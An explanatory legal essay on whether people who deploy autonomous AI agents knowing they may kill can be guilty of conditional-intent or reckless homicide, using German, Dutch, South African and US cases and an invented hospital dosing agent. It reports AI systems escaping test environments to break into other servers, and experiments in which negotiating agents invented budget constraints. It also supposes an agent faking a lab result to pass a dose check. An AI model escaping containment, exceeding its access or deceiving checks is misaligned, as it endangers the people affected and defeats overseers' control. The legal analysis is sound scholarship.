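# Criminal Liability for Knowingly Accepting Lethal Risk from Autonomous AI: Conditional Intent, Recklessness and Depraved Indifference

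## What criminal law means by intent, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law grades a killing by the killer's state of mind. Some people kill on purpose, and others cause a death by pure accident. A large group falls between these extremes because they wanted nobody to die but knew that their conduct might kill someone and went ahead. In civil-law countries such as Germany and Switzerland, where criminal law rests on a code, knowingly accepting a possible death can count as a form of intent, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis* or conditional intent. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges built up much of the law case by case, the usual category is recklessness, and in some American states an extreme form of it amounts to murder.

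Courts developed these doctrines for human acts and ordinary machines. It is less clear how they apply to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. If such an agent causes a death that nobody wanted, a prosecutor may still ask what the people who let it run knew at the time.

### One death, several possible crimes

*Homicide in German Law* (Andoor, 2020) lists murder (section 211 of the code), manslaughter (section 212) and negligent manslaughter (section 222) as separate German offences. Conditional intent is enough for section 212, while a person who was only negligent falls under section 222. German and Swiss law punish negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it, so for many other offences, whether a person had conditional intent or was only negligent can determine whether they committed a crime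 at all.

In the Californian case *People v. Knoller*, the courts drew similarly fine distinctions about what a defendant must know to be guilty of murder. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. The dogs then killed a neighbour in the hallway of the couple's apartment building. A jury convicted Knoller of both second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter for that one death. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder count, reasoning that murder required knowledge that death was highly probable. The Court of Appeal thought it enough that she had consciously disregarded a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court rejected both views and required awareness that she was endangering another person's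 life. Californian lawyers call this awareness, combined with conscious disregard of the danger, implied malice.

Prosecutors have had less success with companies. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto, arguing that executives knew about the design flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Neither outcome means that companies can't be convicted of homicide, because the Indiana jury simply did not find criminal recklessness in Ford's case and no Arizona jury considered Uber's conduct.

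### The mental states in order

Suppose a roofer throws broken tiles into a street and one kills a passer-by. Only the roofer's state of mind differs between the rows below.

| Mental state | Meaning | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting in order to cause the death | He aims the tile at a neighbour he wants dead |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the death will follow, whether or not one wants it | He only wants to clear the roof, but tips a full load onto a man he can see directly below |
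| Conditional intent (civil law) | Foreseeing the death as possible and accepting it | He sees that a tile may kill someone and puts up with that, because he wants to get home early |
| Recklessness (common law) | Knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk | He knows that people walk past and throws anyway, without a good reason |
| Conscious negligence (civil law) | Foreseeing the death as possible but trusting that it will not happen | He thinks of passers-by, but trusts that the street will stay empty at that hour |
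| Unnoticed negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed | He never thinks about the street at all |

If the roofer had fenced off the pavement and posted a lookout, and a stranger had climbed the fence, there would probably be no crime.

The common-law rows follow the Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* gives the Code's hierarchy of mental states as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. It also points out that judges and juries infer a person's state of mind from the circumstances. In the roofer's case, these would include what he could see and whether anyone had warned him.

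Several other terms describe particular points on this scale. Gross negligence is a failure of care so serious that the law punishes it as a crime, in some systems even where the person did not notice the risk. English law has an offence of gross negligence manslaughter. Depraved indifference is an utter disregard for human life, which in some US states can turn a reckless killing into murder. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one strongly suspects, and some courts treat it as knowledge. A roofer who heard voices below and deliberately avoided looking over the edge might count as wilfully blind to the people there.

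### Why recklessness is not the same as conditional intent

Recklessness and conditional intent have separate rows in the table, but they overlap because they depend on different questions. For recklessness, a court asks whether the person knew of the risk and whether taking it was unjustified, while for conditional intent it asks whether the person accepted the harm. The test for conditional intent appears in Article 12 of the Swiss Confederation's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), reprinted in English in Lawbrary's *Intention and negligence*, under which a person acts wilfully as soon as he regards the result as possible "and accepts this".

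A person can accept a death without wanting it. *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* describes a German case in which robbers strangled a man with a leather belt to break his resistance. They thought he might die and found that extremely unwelcome, but the Federal Court of Justice held that they had killed him with conditional intent.

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff (2019), in *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, argues that the Anglo-American idea of recklessness is too broad because it covers two different kinds of wrongdoer. His examples are Alan, who does not care whether the harm happens, and Beryl, who thinks it probably won't happen and hopes it won't. Both know of the risk, so English law treats both as reckless if the risk was unreasonable. Under the German scheme, Alan has conditional intent, whereas Beryl is at most consciously negligent. Duff doubts that "reckless"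 is the right word for someone like Beryl.

If the roofer kills a pedestrian, he may be reckless under English law whether he was indifferent to that possibility or trusted that the street would be empty. Under German law, he killed intentionally in the first case and negligently in the second. German courts have to put every conscious risk-taker in one of these two categories because, as *The Fault Element in the History of German Criminal Theory* notes, German law has no category of recklessness between them.

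The two tests can also differ in the opposite direction. A surgeon may begin a desperate operation knowing that it could well kill the patient, and having come to terms with that. She is not reckless, because the risk is worth taking for the patient's sake. Whether she "accepted" the death is a separate question, and a civil-law lawyer would normally clear her because the operation was lawful, without needing to deny that she foresaw the risk.

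Some of these terms are easy to mistranslate. The French *dol éventuel* looks equivalent to *dolus eventualis*, but it corresponds more closely to German conscious negligence, and French law does not treat it as intent. Terminology is also inconsistent outside criminal law. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) compared rules on compensation for harm in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* and found that legal systems often use "fault", "culpability" and "negligence" interchangeably.

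### The other American meaning of "conditional intent"

American lawyers also use "conditional intent" in a different sense, to mean an intention to do something if a certain condition arises. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holloway v. United States* (1999). François Holloway and an accomplice followed cars they wanted until the drivers parked, and the accomplice then demanded the keys at gunpoint. The accomplice testified that the plan was to harm nobody, but that he would have used the gun if a driver had given him a "hard time". The federal carjacking statute required an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm", and Holloway argued that this meant an intent to harm the driver whatever the driver did.

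Seven justices disagreed. They held that it was enough if the defendant, when demanding the car, intended to kill or seriously harm the driver if necessary. They relied partly on a 1912 Illinois case in which a union organiser threatened to shoot a worker unless he took off his overalls and quit work. Under a similar rule in the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that in ordinary English nobody "intends" something that depends on a condition they hope will not occur. Justice Thomas also dissented, because he saw no settled tradition behind the majority's usage.

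The two meanings are easy to confuse because in both the defendant may hope that nobody gets hurt. A roofer with the *Holloway* kind of intent has decided to drop a tile on his neighbour unless the neighbour moves his van, so if the van stays, he kills on purpose. A roofer with *dolus eventualis* decides only to throw tiles, and accepts that one may kill someone. A company that releases an AI agent in the ordinary course of business has no plan to kill, even a conditional one, so *Holloway* is of little use against it. In debates about accepted risk, "conditional intent" means only *dolus eventualis*.

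### Developers, deployers, users and the agent itself

At least three parties may be involved in an AI agent's actions. The developer builds and releases the agent, the deployer puts it to work in a particular setting, such as a bank or a hospital, and the user gives it tasks. The developer and deployer may be the same party. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an agent as operating inside nested instructions: the developer fixes its capabilities and safeguards, and the user's prompt sets the goal. Prosecutors often find it easiest to charge the person closest to the harm. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (Chen, July 2026) reports one such charge, against the driver.

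An agent differs from an ordinary tool because it chooses its own steps. An infusion pump delivers the rate that a nurse typed in, whereas an agent with the goal of keeping a patient's blood pressure stable would work out the rate itself and might change the drug. Gervais and Nay tested this independence in fifty trials. They gave an agent the job of setting up a working server, then sabotaged the attempt with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It looked for another route, sometimes switching to a different programming language, and it did not change the goal in any trial. These coding trials don't show how an agent would choose drug doses, but they make it harder for a deployer to claim surprise merely because an agent reached its goal by a route that nobody had specified.

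Some scholars think this independence breaks the usual link between a human mind and a crime. Krook traces the idea to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who in 2004 coined the term "responsibility gap" for harms caused by learning machines that their makers can neither predict nor control. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes the related argument that an AI system's own decisions put so much distance between the human and the harmful act that the mental state requirement is not met.

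The argument is strong where the offence requires purpose or knowledge, since nobody at the company chose the act that did the damage. It is weaker for recklessness and conditional intent, because the prosecution must prove awareness of a danger to life, which a person can have without foreseeing the exact mistake. Gervais and Nay therefore move the inquiry from the moment of harm to the decision to deploy. The agent's own guilt is not at issue because it is not a legal person, and Krook adds that it cannot have a guilty mind as the law currently defines one.

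Recent hacking incidents have divided lawyers along these lines, though nobody died in them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports the reactions of lawyers and officials. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, noted that the main federal hacking statute refers to acting "knowingly" or "intentionally", and saw no sign that the companies had told their agents to enter anyone's network. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department did have statutes it could use against a company that had been reckless in testing its agents. The FBI director, Kash Patel, suggested going after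 people who had created such models in order to commit a crime, an approach that would cover only the top row of the table.

### An invented case: the hospital agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that sets drug doses in hospitals. The agent handles 2 million orders a year, and no human checks a dose before the patient receives it. An internal estimate puts the chance of a fatal error at one order in a million, or about two deaths a year. A safety engineer asks in writing for a pharmacist to check the doses. The chief executive reads the request and refuses it because of the cost. Months later, the agent sets a dose that kills a patient.

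The company is the deployer, and the doctors who enter the orders are the users. If the company bought the agent from another firm, that firm is the developer. None of them wanted the patient to die, which rules out purpose. Knowledge is also doubtful, because the chief executive had reason to expect some deaths among the 2 million orders but could not have known who would die or when. Lawyers call this statistical knowledge and disagree about its legal significance.

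Unnoticed negligence looks just as unlikely, because the engineer had put the danger in writing. That leaves the categories in the middle of the table, and the facts so far are not enough to decide between them. The chief executive may have accepted some deaths in exchange for a cheaper service, or may have believed that the estimate was too pessimistic. A court applying the recklessness test would also want to know how often doctors and pharmacists make fatal dosing errors, since an agent that kills less often than they do may not be an unjustified risk.

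## The view that conditional intent reaches deployers in civil-law countries

In Germany, the Netherlands and South Africa, a director who expects an AI agent to kill somebody, hopes that it won't, and runs it anyway may legally have intended the death, because conditional intent counts as intent there. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "intend". A German court normally has to impose at least five years in prison for manslaughter, which requires intent, but can impose at most five for negligent manslaughter.

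The argument for applying conditional intent to deployers begins with the time they have to decide. Defendants in conditional-intent cases have often acted in a hurry, during a robbery, in a fight or while driving. A deployer can spend weeks reading test results, order more tests and delay the launch. If a deployer knows that the agent may kill someone and launches it anyway because the safeguard costs too much, it is hard to see why a court should be more lenient than with someone who decided in seconds.

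### The German test

The German Criminal Code does not define intent, so the definition comes from the courts. The Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, or BGH) restated it in BGH (2018), the earlier of two rulings on a fatal street race in Berlin. The knowledge element requires the offender to recognise death as a possible and not entirely remote result of his actions. The will element requires him to approve of the death, or at least come to terms with it for the sake of his goal, and he can meet this requirement even if he is indifferent to the death or does not want it. If he seriously trusts that nobody will die, he is only consciously negligent, but a vague hope does not count as serious trust.

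In the BGH's 1955 leather-belt case, the robbers first rejected the belt because they feared it would kill their victim, and planned to knock him out with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, so they used the belt. The court held that they had approved of the death "in the legal sense", because they were willing to put up with it if they could not get the money otherwise. A company that considers a safer design, finds it too expensive and releases the dangerous one has made a similar choice, at least in theory.

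German judges must then weigh everything they know about the act and the offender, including his personality, his mental state at the time and his motives. The objective danger of the act is important evidence for both elements, because someone who does something very likely to kill will usually have noticed the danger and will struggle to explain why he trusted that nothing would happen. But the BGH does not treat danger or probability as decisive on its own, even for extremely dangerous acts, and it has set no percentage above which a risk-taker automatically has conditional intent.

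### The Berlin street race

At about half past midnight on 1 February 2016, two men, H. and N., raced each other along the Kurfürstendamm, a main shopping street in Berlin, running red lights. At the last crossing, H. was driving at 160 to 170 km/h where the limit was 50. He hit a car that had entered from the right on a green light, and its driver died at the scene. The Berlin Regional Court sentenced both men to life in prison for murder, the first German court to do so after an illegal race (Davaanyam, Wolff and Khalaf, 2021, *Developments in German Criminal Law*).

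The BGH quashed both convictions in 2018, mainly because the Regional Court had dated the men's intent too late. The Regional Court had found that they accepted a death "at the latest" when they drove into the crossing, but also that by then neither could have avoided the crash. Intent formed after the last chance to act differently is legally irrelevant, because nothing the offender does afterwards causes the death.

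The BGH also objected to how the Regional Court treated the danger to the drivers themselves. A driver who knows that a crash could badly hurt him may well trust that there will be no crash. The Regional Court had dismissed this point, reasoning that people in powerful cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that there is no such general rule, and that the Regional Court had itself found the men willing to accept the death of N.'s passenger, who was sitting in one of those cars.

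At the retrial the Regional Court convicted both men of murder again, with more careful findings. It found that H. came out of a bend about 250 metres before the crossing and saw the red light. He knew that there was still traffic and that he could not see into the side street. He could have braked, but he was behind, and acquaintances were waiting beyond the crossing, so he accelerated as hard as he could. He thought it possible that he would hit a car coming from the side street and kill the people in it. He expected only slight injuries himself, since the front of a modern car gives much better protection than the side.

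In BGH (2020) the court upheld H.'s conviction. It defined conditional intent as it had two years earlier, but the findings of fact were different, and the court gave a clearer rule about danger to oneself, under which only the kind of accident that actually happened matters. H. may have trusted that no lorry would come out of the side street, but that did not help him if he had accepted a collision with a car, which is what happened.

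One objection was that H. had every reason to count on not crashing, since a crash would also lose him the race. The BGH thought the Regional Court could still find acceptance, because H. knew he could win only by taking the maximum risk and wanted to win so badly that the other consequences no longer mattered to him. According to a psychologist's report, H. also believed he was a superior driver who could always stop or swerve in time. The BGH gave this belief no weight in the end, because H. knew he would see a crossing car too late to react. He had knowingly given up control of events, so he had no basis for trusting in his skill.

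The BGH overturned N.'s conviction a second time because an agreement to race is not an agreement to kill, and because the Regional Court had not established that H. could still have stopped when N. supposedly joined the plan. In 2021 the Regional Court convicted N. of attempted murder instead. In December 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint against the 2020 ruling, according to the case history published with the BGH's *4 StR 482/19* (2020).

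The 2020 judgment upholding H.'s conviction establishes only that a court may find conditional intent on facts like these. The BGH checks a trial court's findings only for legal errors such as gaps and contradictions, and must accept them even where a different reading of the evidence would have been more natural. Another trial court could therefore have heard the same evidence and found only conscious negligence. In 2018 the BGH also rejected any general presumption for or against intent in "racers" as a group, and it would presumably reject one about "AI companies" too.

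### From the racing driver to the deployer

The Berlin rulings are about cars, so applying them to AI agents is reasoning by analogy. Two differences favour the prosecution. The timing problem from 2018 should rarely arise, because a deployer decides to release the agent before anyone is hurt and can usually switch it off later. An executive is also in no physical danger from an agent that sets drug doses for other people, whereas danger to themselves is the fact that most often helps dangerous drivers. This does not prove that the executive accepted a death, because executives have other reasons to count on a good outcome, such as the lawsuits that would follow a bad one.

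The remark about letting events out of one's hands fits even better, because a deployer who removes the last human check gives up control as knowingly as H. did. But only luck could have kept H. from hitting a car he could not see, whereas an agent normally comes with test results, dose limits and monitoring. These can support serious trust that nobody will die, if the deployer relied on them at the time rather than finding them later while preparing a defence.

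The biggest difference is the size of the danger. The Regional Court considered the risk of a fatal collision at that crossing obviously very high, whereas an agent might make a fatal mistake once in a million orders. German courts rely heavily on dangerousness as evidence of what a person knew and accepted, so if the risk were very low, a prosecutor would need other evidence, probably the deployer's own words.

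Most writers on autonomous systems expect prosecutors to charge negligence. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend refers to people who were reckless or negligent in producing, coding or training a robot, and doubts that investigators can always find such a person among the many contributors to the product. Kızılırmak's *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based mainly on German law, has about four pages on intent and some 150 on negligence, because manufacturers very rarely set out to harm anyone.

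Those four pages still support the wider view in two places. Kızılırmak does not think the opacity of AI rules out intent. Someone who kills with a defective drug can act with intent without understanding how the drug works in the body, and so can someone who uses an AI system. The second passage concerns a product already in operation. If Google's Gemini chatbot began insulting users, Google would have a duty to stop it. If the company knew the insults would inevitably continue and deliberately let them, Kızılırmak thinks intentional liability might follow, since insult is an intentional offence in both Germany and Turkey. This leaves open which individuals in the company would be liable.

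Replacing the insults with deaths does not settle the harder case, in which a company knows only that the harm may continue. A company that knows the harm will inevitably continue has something close to full knowledge, which is more than conditional intent requires. Kızılırmak does not apply conditional intent by name to manufacturers, and remarks that the line between it and conscious negligence is not always easy to draw.

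The same book describes a dispute over how specific the known risk must be. Some German scholars think that a general sense of danger is not enough even for conscious negligence, which in their view requires awareness of a specific risk. If they are right, a deployer who knows only that systems of this type sometimes kill people cannot have conditional intent either, since that is the more demanding category. A memo describing one particular failure would put the deployer in a much worse position.

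### Is foresight enough?

Prosecutors could prove conditional intent more easily if they did not have to prove the will element. A single email may prove that an executive knew of a danger, but few executives write down whether they accepted that someone might die. German scholars have argued for more than a century about whether intent requires this acceptance.

In *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*, an essay on automated driving and criminal law, Gaakeer mentions an influential version of the attitude requirement. Karl Engisch proposed in the 1930s that intent differs from negligence by the offender's indifference to what the law demands. The German scholar Reinhard Frank had earlier proposed a formula meant to make the attitude easier to detect. The judge asks whether the offender would still have acted if he had known for certain that the harm would follow. If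 so, he had intent, and if not, he was negligent.

Frank's formula gives odd results. In a textbook example, a man at a fairground bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand. If he hits the girl he loses the bet, so he would not have fired had he known that he would hit her. Under the formula, he therefore lacks intent, however bad a shot he is. The same would have been true of H., who had nothing to gain from a crash. Frank's other version, in which the offender tells himself that he will act however things turn out, is much closer to what the BGH means by coming to terms with a death.

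The original formula would acquit nearly all executives who deploy an agent, because hardly any would release it if they knew for certain that it would kill a particular patient. Under the later version, a prosecutor could point to an executive who had read the warning and decided to launch whether or not the warning was right.

Ingeborg Puppe, a criminal lawyer in Bonn, is among the best-known critics of the attitude requirement. Puppe (1991), in *Der Vorstellungsinhalt des dolus eventualis*, begins with a passage by the seventeenth-century Saxon jurist Benedict Carpzov about a man who strikes with a sword and means only to wound. Carpzov considered him an intentional killer if the victim died, because he knew or should have known that nobody can control exactly how severe a sword wound will be. Puppe, unlike Carpzov, requires actual knowledge of the danger. On her account, whatever a person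 privately hoped, he has intent if he knowingly creates a danger so great that a sensible person would create it only if he were content with the result.

In *Begriffskonzeptionen des dolus eventualis* (2006), Puppe also rejects the idea that courts can avoid the dispute by collecting indicators of intent. She calls this a dangerous illusion, because only the meaning of intent can determine which indicators count and how much. The Berlin litigation partly supports her. H.'s inflated opinion of his driving is important if intent depends on his attitude, but nearly worthless if it depends on the danger he recognised. The BGH criticised the Regional Court for dismissing that opinion too quickly, then dismissed it itself because H. knew he could not react, which comes close to deciding the will element by what he knew.

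Rolf Dietrich Herzberg's theory is especially relevant to agents that work without supervision. It requires the offender to have recognised an "unshielded" danger, meaning one where only luck, not anyone's care or attention, could still prevent the harm. A pharmacist who reads every dose is a shield in this sense. Under this theory, the executive's decision to do without such a check could matter more than the executive's feelings about it.

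In *The Intention Debate in German Criminal Law*, Taylor (2004) surveyed the competing theories for English-speaking readers and found only Wolfgang Frisch's promising. For Frisch, a person acts intentionally if he realises at the time that he is creating a legally unacceptable risk of the offence. Taylor gives the example of a driver who overtakes on a blind corner. She creates such a risk whether she trusts that the road is clear or doesn't care. In a companion article, *Concepts of Intention in German Criminal Law* (2004), Taylor describes the will element as unknown to the common law. Removing it would bring German intent much closer to recklessness.

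That closeness also gives rise to the main objection. Gaakeer warns that if awareness of an abstract risk were enough for conditional intent, its distinction from negligence would blur, and drivers of automated cars would move towards strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. Everyone who turns on a driving system knows in the abstract that it may kill someone. This is a serious problem for a theory under which any foreseen possibility is enough, but less of one for Puppe, who requires a very great danger, or for Frisch, whose theory depends on where society draws the line of permissible risk.

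The foresight theories help a prosecutor by making an executive's hopes irrelevant, but Puppe's version requires a danger far greater than one fatal error in a million orders. Under the BGH's approach, a smaller danger can be enough if there is good evidence that the defendant accepted it.

### The Netherlands and South Africa

Dutch courts ask how likely the result was before they ask whether the defendant accepted it. The Dutch Supreme Court set out the modern test in 2003, in a case about a man with HIV who had unprotected sex. The defendant must have knowingly accepted a considerable chance (*aanmerkelijke kans*) that the result would occur. Courts judge whether a chance is considerable by general experience, and the threshold is no lower when the possible harm is grave. In 2005 the court held that unprotected sex with an HIV-positive person was dangerous but did not create a considerable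 chance of infection unless special circumstances raised the risk. The chance of infection from a single contact is below one in a hundred for most kinds of sex. In 2018 the court explained that a considerable chance means a real and not improbable possibility in the circumstances.

A Dutch defendant who knew of a considerable chance may still not have accepted it. Gaakeer describes a 1996 case in which a man driving at twice the speed limit killed all five people in another car. The Supreme Court judged him extremely negligent but found no intent, because he had not consciously accepted that his speeding might kill him too. The BGH reasons the same way when it considers the danger to the driver. When the defendant has not revealed his thoughts, Dutch judges may infer acceptance if the act looked clearly directed at the result and nothing suggests otherwise.

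South Africa has a mixed legal system, and its criminal law grew out of Roman-Dutch law and later absorbed a great deal of English law. For murder by *dolus eventualis*, the defendant must have actually foreseen the possibility of death and reconciled himself to it. In *Humphreys* (2013), a minibus driver taking children to school overtook a line of waiting cars and drove onto a closed level crossing. A train hit the minibus and killed ten of the children. The Supreme Court of Appeal accepted that he had foreseen deaths but replaced his murder convictions with culpable homicide, the South African offence of negligent killing. The court reasoned that he had crossed successfully in the same way before and that nothing suggested he was willing to die himself, so he must have thought he would get through again.

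The same court reached the opposite result in *Pistorius* (2015). The athlete Oscar Pistorius fired four shots through the locked door of a small toilet and killed his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp. The trial judge convicted him of culpable homicide, partly because he had not foreseen that Steenkamp was the person inside. The Supreme Court of Appeal replaced this with a murder conviction. It held that he must have foreseen that whoever was behind the door might die, and that the person's identity was irrelevant because he fired anyway. In South Africa, a defence based on identity would therefore probably not help much if a deployer didn't know which patient the agent would harm. However, firing four shots into a tiny room is far more likely to kill someone than placing one order on a hospital system.

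Not every civil-law country would allow a prosecution of this kind. France relies on involuntary homicide and an endangerment offence instead. Italian judges recognise conditional intent, and a trial court convicted a ThyssenKrupp executive of intentional homicide over a factory fire. Higher courts, however, reduced this to a negligence offence. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, has its own definition of intent, and national case law does not settle what that definition means.

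### The hospital agent under the three tests

In the hypothetical hospital case, the chief executive refused to pay for a pharmacist despite an estimate of one fatal error per million orders. In Germany, the chief executive would personally be the defendant because German law has no criminal liability for companies. Weigend reports that a bill to introduce a semi-criminal form of such liability failed in 2021.

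The defence would say that a one-in-a-million chance of death per order is an entirely remote possibility. The prosecution would reply that the agent handles 2 million orders a year, so the company's own estimate implies roughly an 86% chance of at least one death a year. Even if the court accepted that figure, it would still have to decide whether the chief executive came to terms with a death. The refusal alone does not settle that, and since the court has to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, it would probably convict of negligent manslaughter at most.

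The German answer would change if the chief executive had written that the company could live with two deaths a year. That would show that the chief executive believed the figure and accepted it. The prosecution might then argue for murder, because under the German code an intentional killing is murder if it is done out of greed. The details of the engineer's warning could also matter. If the engineer had warned of overdoses caused by wrongly entered body weights, but the patient died because the agent confused two patients' records, the defence could argue that nobody had considered this course of events. The BGH tied H.'s intent to a course of events that he had actually considered possible. But German courts overlook small differences between what was foreseen and what happened, and might decide that the two dosing errors are similar enough.

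In the Netherlands the same message would probably make no difference. Conditional intent there requires the defendant to have accepted a considerable chance of death, and one fatal error in a million orders is far below the risk that the Dutch Supreme Court considered too small in 2005. The prosecution could try to add up the risk over all patients, but the HIV rulings give little support for that. It would need to identify a group of patients for whom the danger was much greater. If the engineer had reported that the agent confused two units of weight in newborns and gave a fatal dose in one case out of twenty, and the chief executive had left it running on the neonatal ward, a Dutch court could find both that the chance was considerable and that the executive had accepted it.

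A South African court would probably find that the chief executive, having read the estimate, foresaw a death. The dispute would then be over whether the chief executive was reconciled to that death, and after *Humphreys* the agent's past record would be important. Suppose the agent had already worked for two years without a fatal error when the engineer made the request. On the company's estimate, the 4 million orders it handled should have produced about four deaths, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%. The chief executive would have had a respectable reason to think the estimate was wrong. The chief executive could not rely on that reason if the agent had already killed one patient in the way the engineer described and the chief executive had then refused the pharmacist a second time.

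## The view that recklessness and depraved indifference reach deployers in common-law countries

In many American states recklessness is enough for manslaughter, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the chief executive in the hospital case came to terms with a patient's death. The prosecutor would have to prove that the chief executive knew of the danger and ran the agent anyway without a good enough reason. The engineer's written request is strong evidence that the chief executive knew, and the refusal to pay for a pharmacist bears on whether the reason was good enough.

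Supporters of this view treat the human decision to expose people to the agent as the criminal act and the death as its result, much as if a haulage firm had sent out a lorry with bad brakes, so they don't need a new doctrine for machines. They also don't need to treat the deployer as an accomplice, since in the hospital case there is no other killer for the company to assist. This avoids a problem that Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI may raise. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, argues that a chatbot's developers can't be accomplices to a user's murder unless they want to further it.

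### The four parts of recklessness

Many US state legislatures drew on the Model Penal Code for their criminal codes. To prove that a person recklessly caused a death under the Code, the prosecution must show that he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk that his conduct would cause it. It must also show that disregarding the risk was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would do in his situation.

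Awareness means that the defendant actually knew of a danger to life. A deployer who knows that an agent sometimes orders fatal doses is aware of such a danger, even without foreseeing the particular mistake the agent makes.

The Code sets no minimum probability for a substantial risk. On a common reading, the chance of death must be weighed together with the reason for taking it, so a small chance can be enough if the reason is bad. If someone points a thousand-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun, the risk is 0.1%, yet it is hard to imagine a jury acquitting because the number is low.

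Justification depends heavily on how a court describes the decision. The deployer has an excellent reason if the decision was to replace tired doctors with an agent that makes fewer mistakes. A prosecutor would instead describe it as a decision to run the agent without a pharmacist. The court would then compare the agent with one checked by a pharmacist, rather than with the doctors, and the only reason on record for the decision is cost.

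The gross-deviation requirement protects people whose poor judgement many others would have shared. If most hospitals ran similar agents without a pharmacist, a jury might find the refusal regrettable and still acquit.

### The decision to deploy

Gervais and Nay make the fullest argument for applying this test to AI. They argue that developers, and often deployers, know their systems may behave unpredictably, so releasing a powerful system into a high-risk field without adequate safeguards may be reckless. As researchers document how persistently agents pursue their goals, deployers can less plausibly say that they didn't know. On this approach, courts would increasingly judge deployments in fields such as healthcare by the recklessness standard and would keep negligence for risks not yet documented.

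Some of this evidence comes from their own server-building trials, in which they randomly varied the order and severity of the sabotage. The agent finished the job more often when all four kinds of failure occurred at once than when the sabotage was mild, apparently because small repairs no longer worked and it had to start over with a different design. In several trials that counted as failures, it had written complete code that the sabotaged machine could not run.

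In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One had instructions to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect the seller's intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents bluffed by opening with extreme offers and inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

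These results support a general claim about agents better than a claim about death. Nobody's life depended on the server or the licence, and a person who is reckless about death must know of a risk of death, not just a risk of being surprised. The finding that the agent never changed its goal is slightly reassuring. But a hospital needs to know whether an agent treats a safety limit as a rule or as one more obstacle, like a missing file, and the server trials had no safety limit. The bluffing is more worrying, because an agent that makes up a budget to win a negotiation might conceivably make up a laboratory result to get a dose past a check. But bluffing is normal in negotiations, and it would take a test in a hospital setting to find out whether an agent would also do it there.

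The argument also has a legal gap. A published experiment is evidence of negligence, because a careful deployer ought to have read it. But recklessness requires proof that this particular deployer knew of the risk, as Gervais and Nay acknowledge. Publication can help a jury infer knowledge, especially if the company's safety team had circulated the paper, but a stress test of the company's own agent would be much better evidence. Gervais and Nay suggest that deployers who decline to run such tests may be wilfully blind. Even so, they want criminal law to remain a backstop, because stretching its mental-state requirements too far could damage its credibility.

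### What turns a reckless killing into murder

Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, but it is murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to the value of human life. Firing into a crowd is the usual example. The drafters thought that some reckless killers are as blameworthy as people who kill knowingly, and left juries to decide which ones.

New York's murder statute covers someone who recklessly creates a grave risk of death "under circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life". For about twenty years after *People v. Register* (1983), the state's courts treated this phrase as a description of how dangerous the situation was. That rule would have helped prosecutors of AI deployers, because a sufficiently dangerous launch could have been murder regardless of how the executives felt about the danger.

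New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, abandoned the rule in a case about an attempted suicide. In February 2003 Larry Feingold, an administrative law judge, sealed the door of his Manhattan apartment with tape, turned on the gas, took tranquillisers and fell asleep. Hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that wrecked his walls and badly damaged neighbouring apartments. He survived, and nobody else was seriously hurt. Prosecutors charged him with first-degree reckless endangerment, an offence with the same depraved indifference wording as the murder statute.

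The trial judge found that Feingold had been extremely reckless, but out of depression and absorption in his own troubles rather than a lack of regard for other people's lives. The judge convicted him anyway because he thought *Register* required it. Judge Smith (2006), in *People v Feingold*, wrote for the majority that depraved indifference is itself a mental state, and that a court can't convict a defendant of a crime that requires it after finding that he lacked it. The Court of Appeals reduced the conviction to the second-degree offence, which requires only recklessness. Judge Ciparick dissented, arguing that never even thinking about the people one is endangering may itself show depraved indifference.

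Many executives would be more like Feingold than like someone shooting into a crowd. A founder who launches an unsafe agent while preoccupied with a rival's product is reckless, but perhaps not indifferent to whether patients die. After *Feingold*, the danger alone is no longer enough to prove depraved indifference murder, though a jury can still infer indifference from the circumstances. Smith accepted that another judge might have inferred it from the same explosion.

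The New York Court of Appeals has held that depraved indifference murder rarely fits the killing of a single chosen victim, because someone who stabs a particular person usually wants to hurt that person. The examples of depraved indifference that Smith repeats are a time bomb in a public place and an open lions' cage at the zoo. Deploying an agent that endangers thousands of patients whom nobody has picked out is closer to these examples than to a stabbing, which favours the prosecution on this point.

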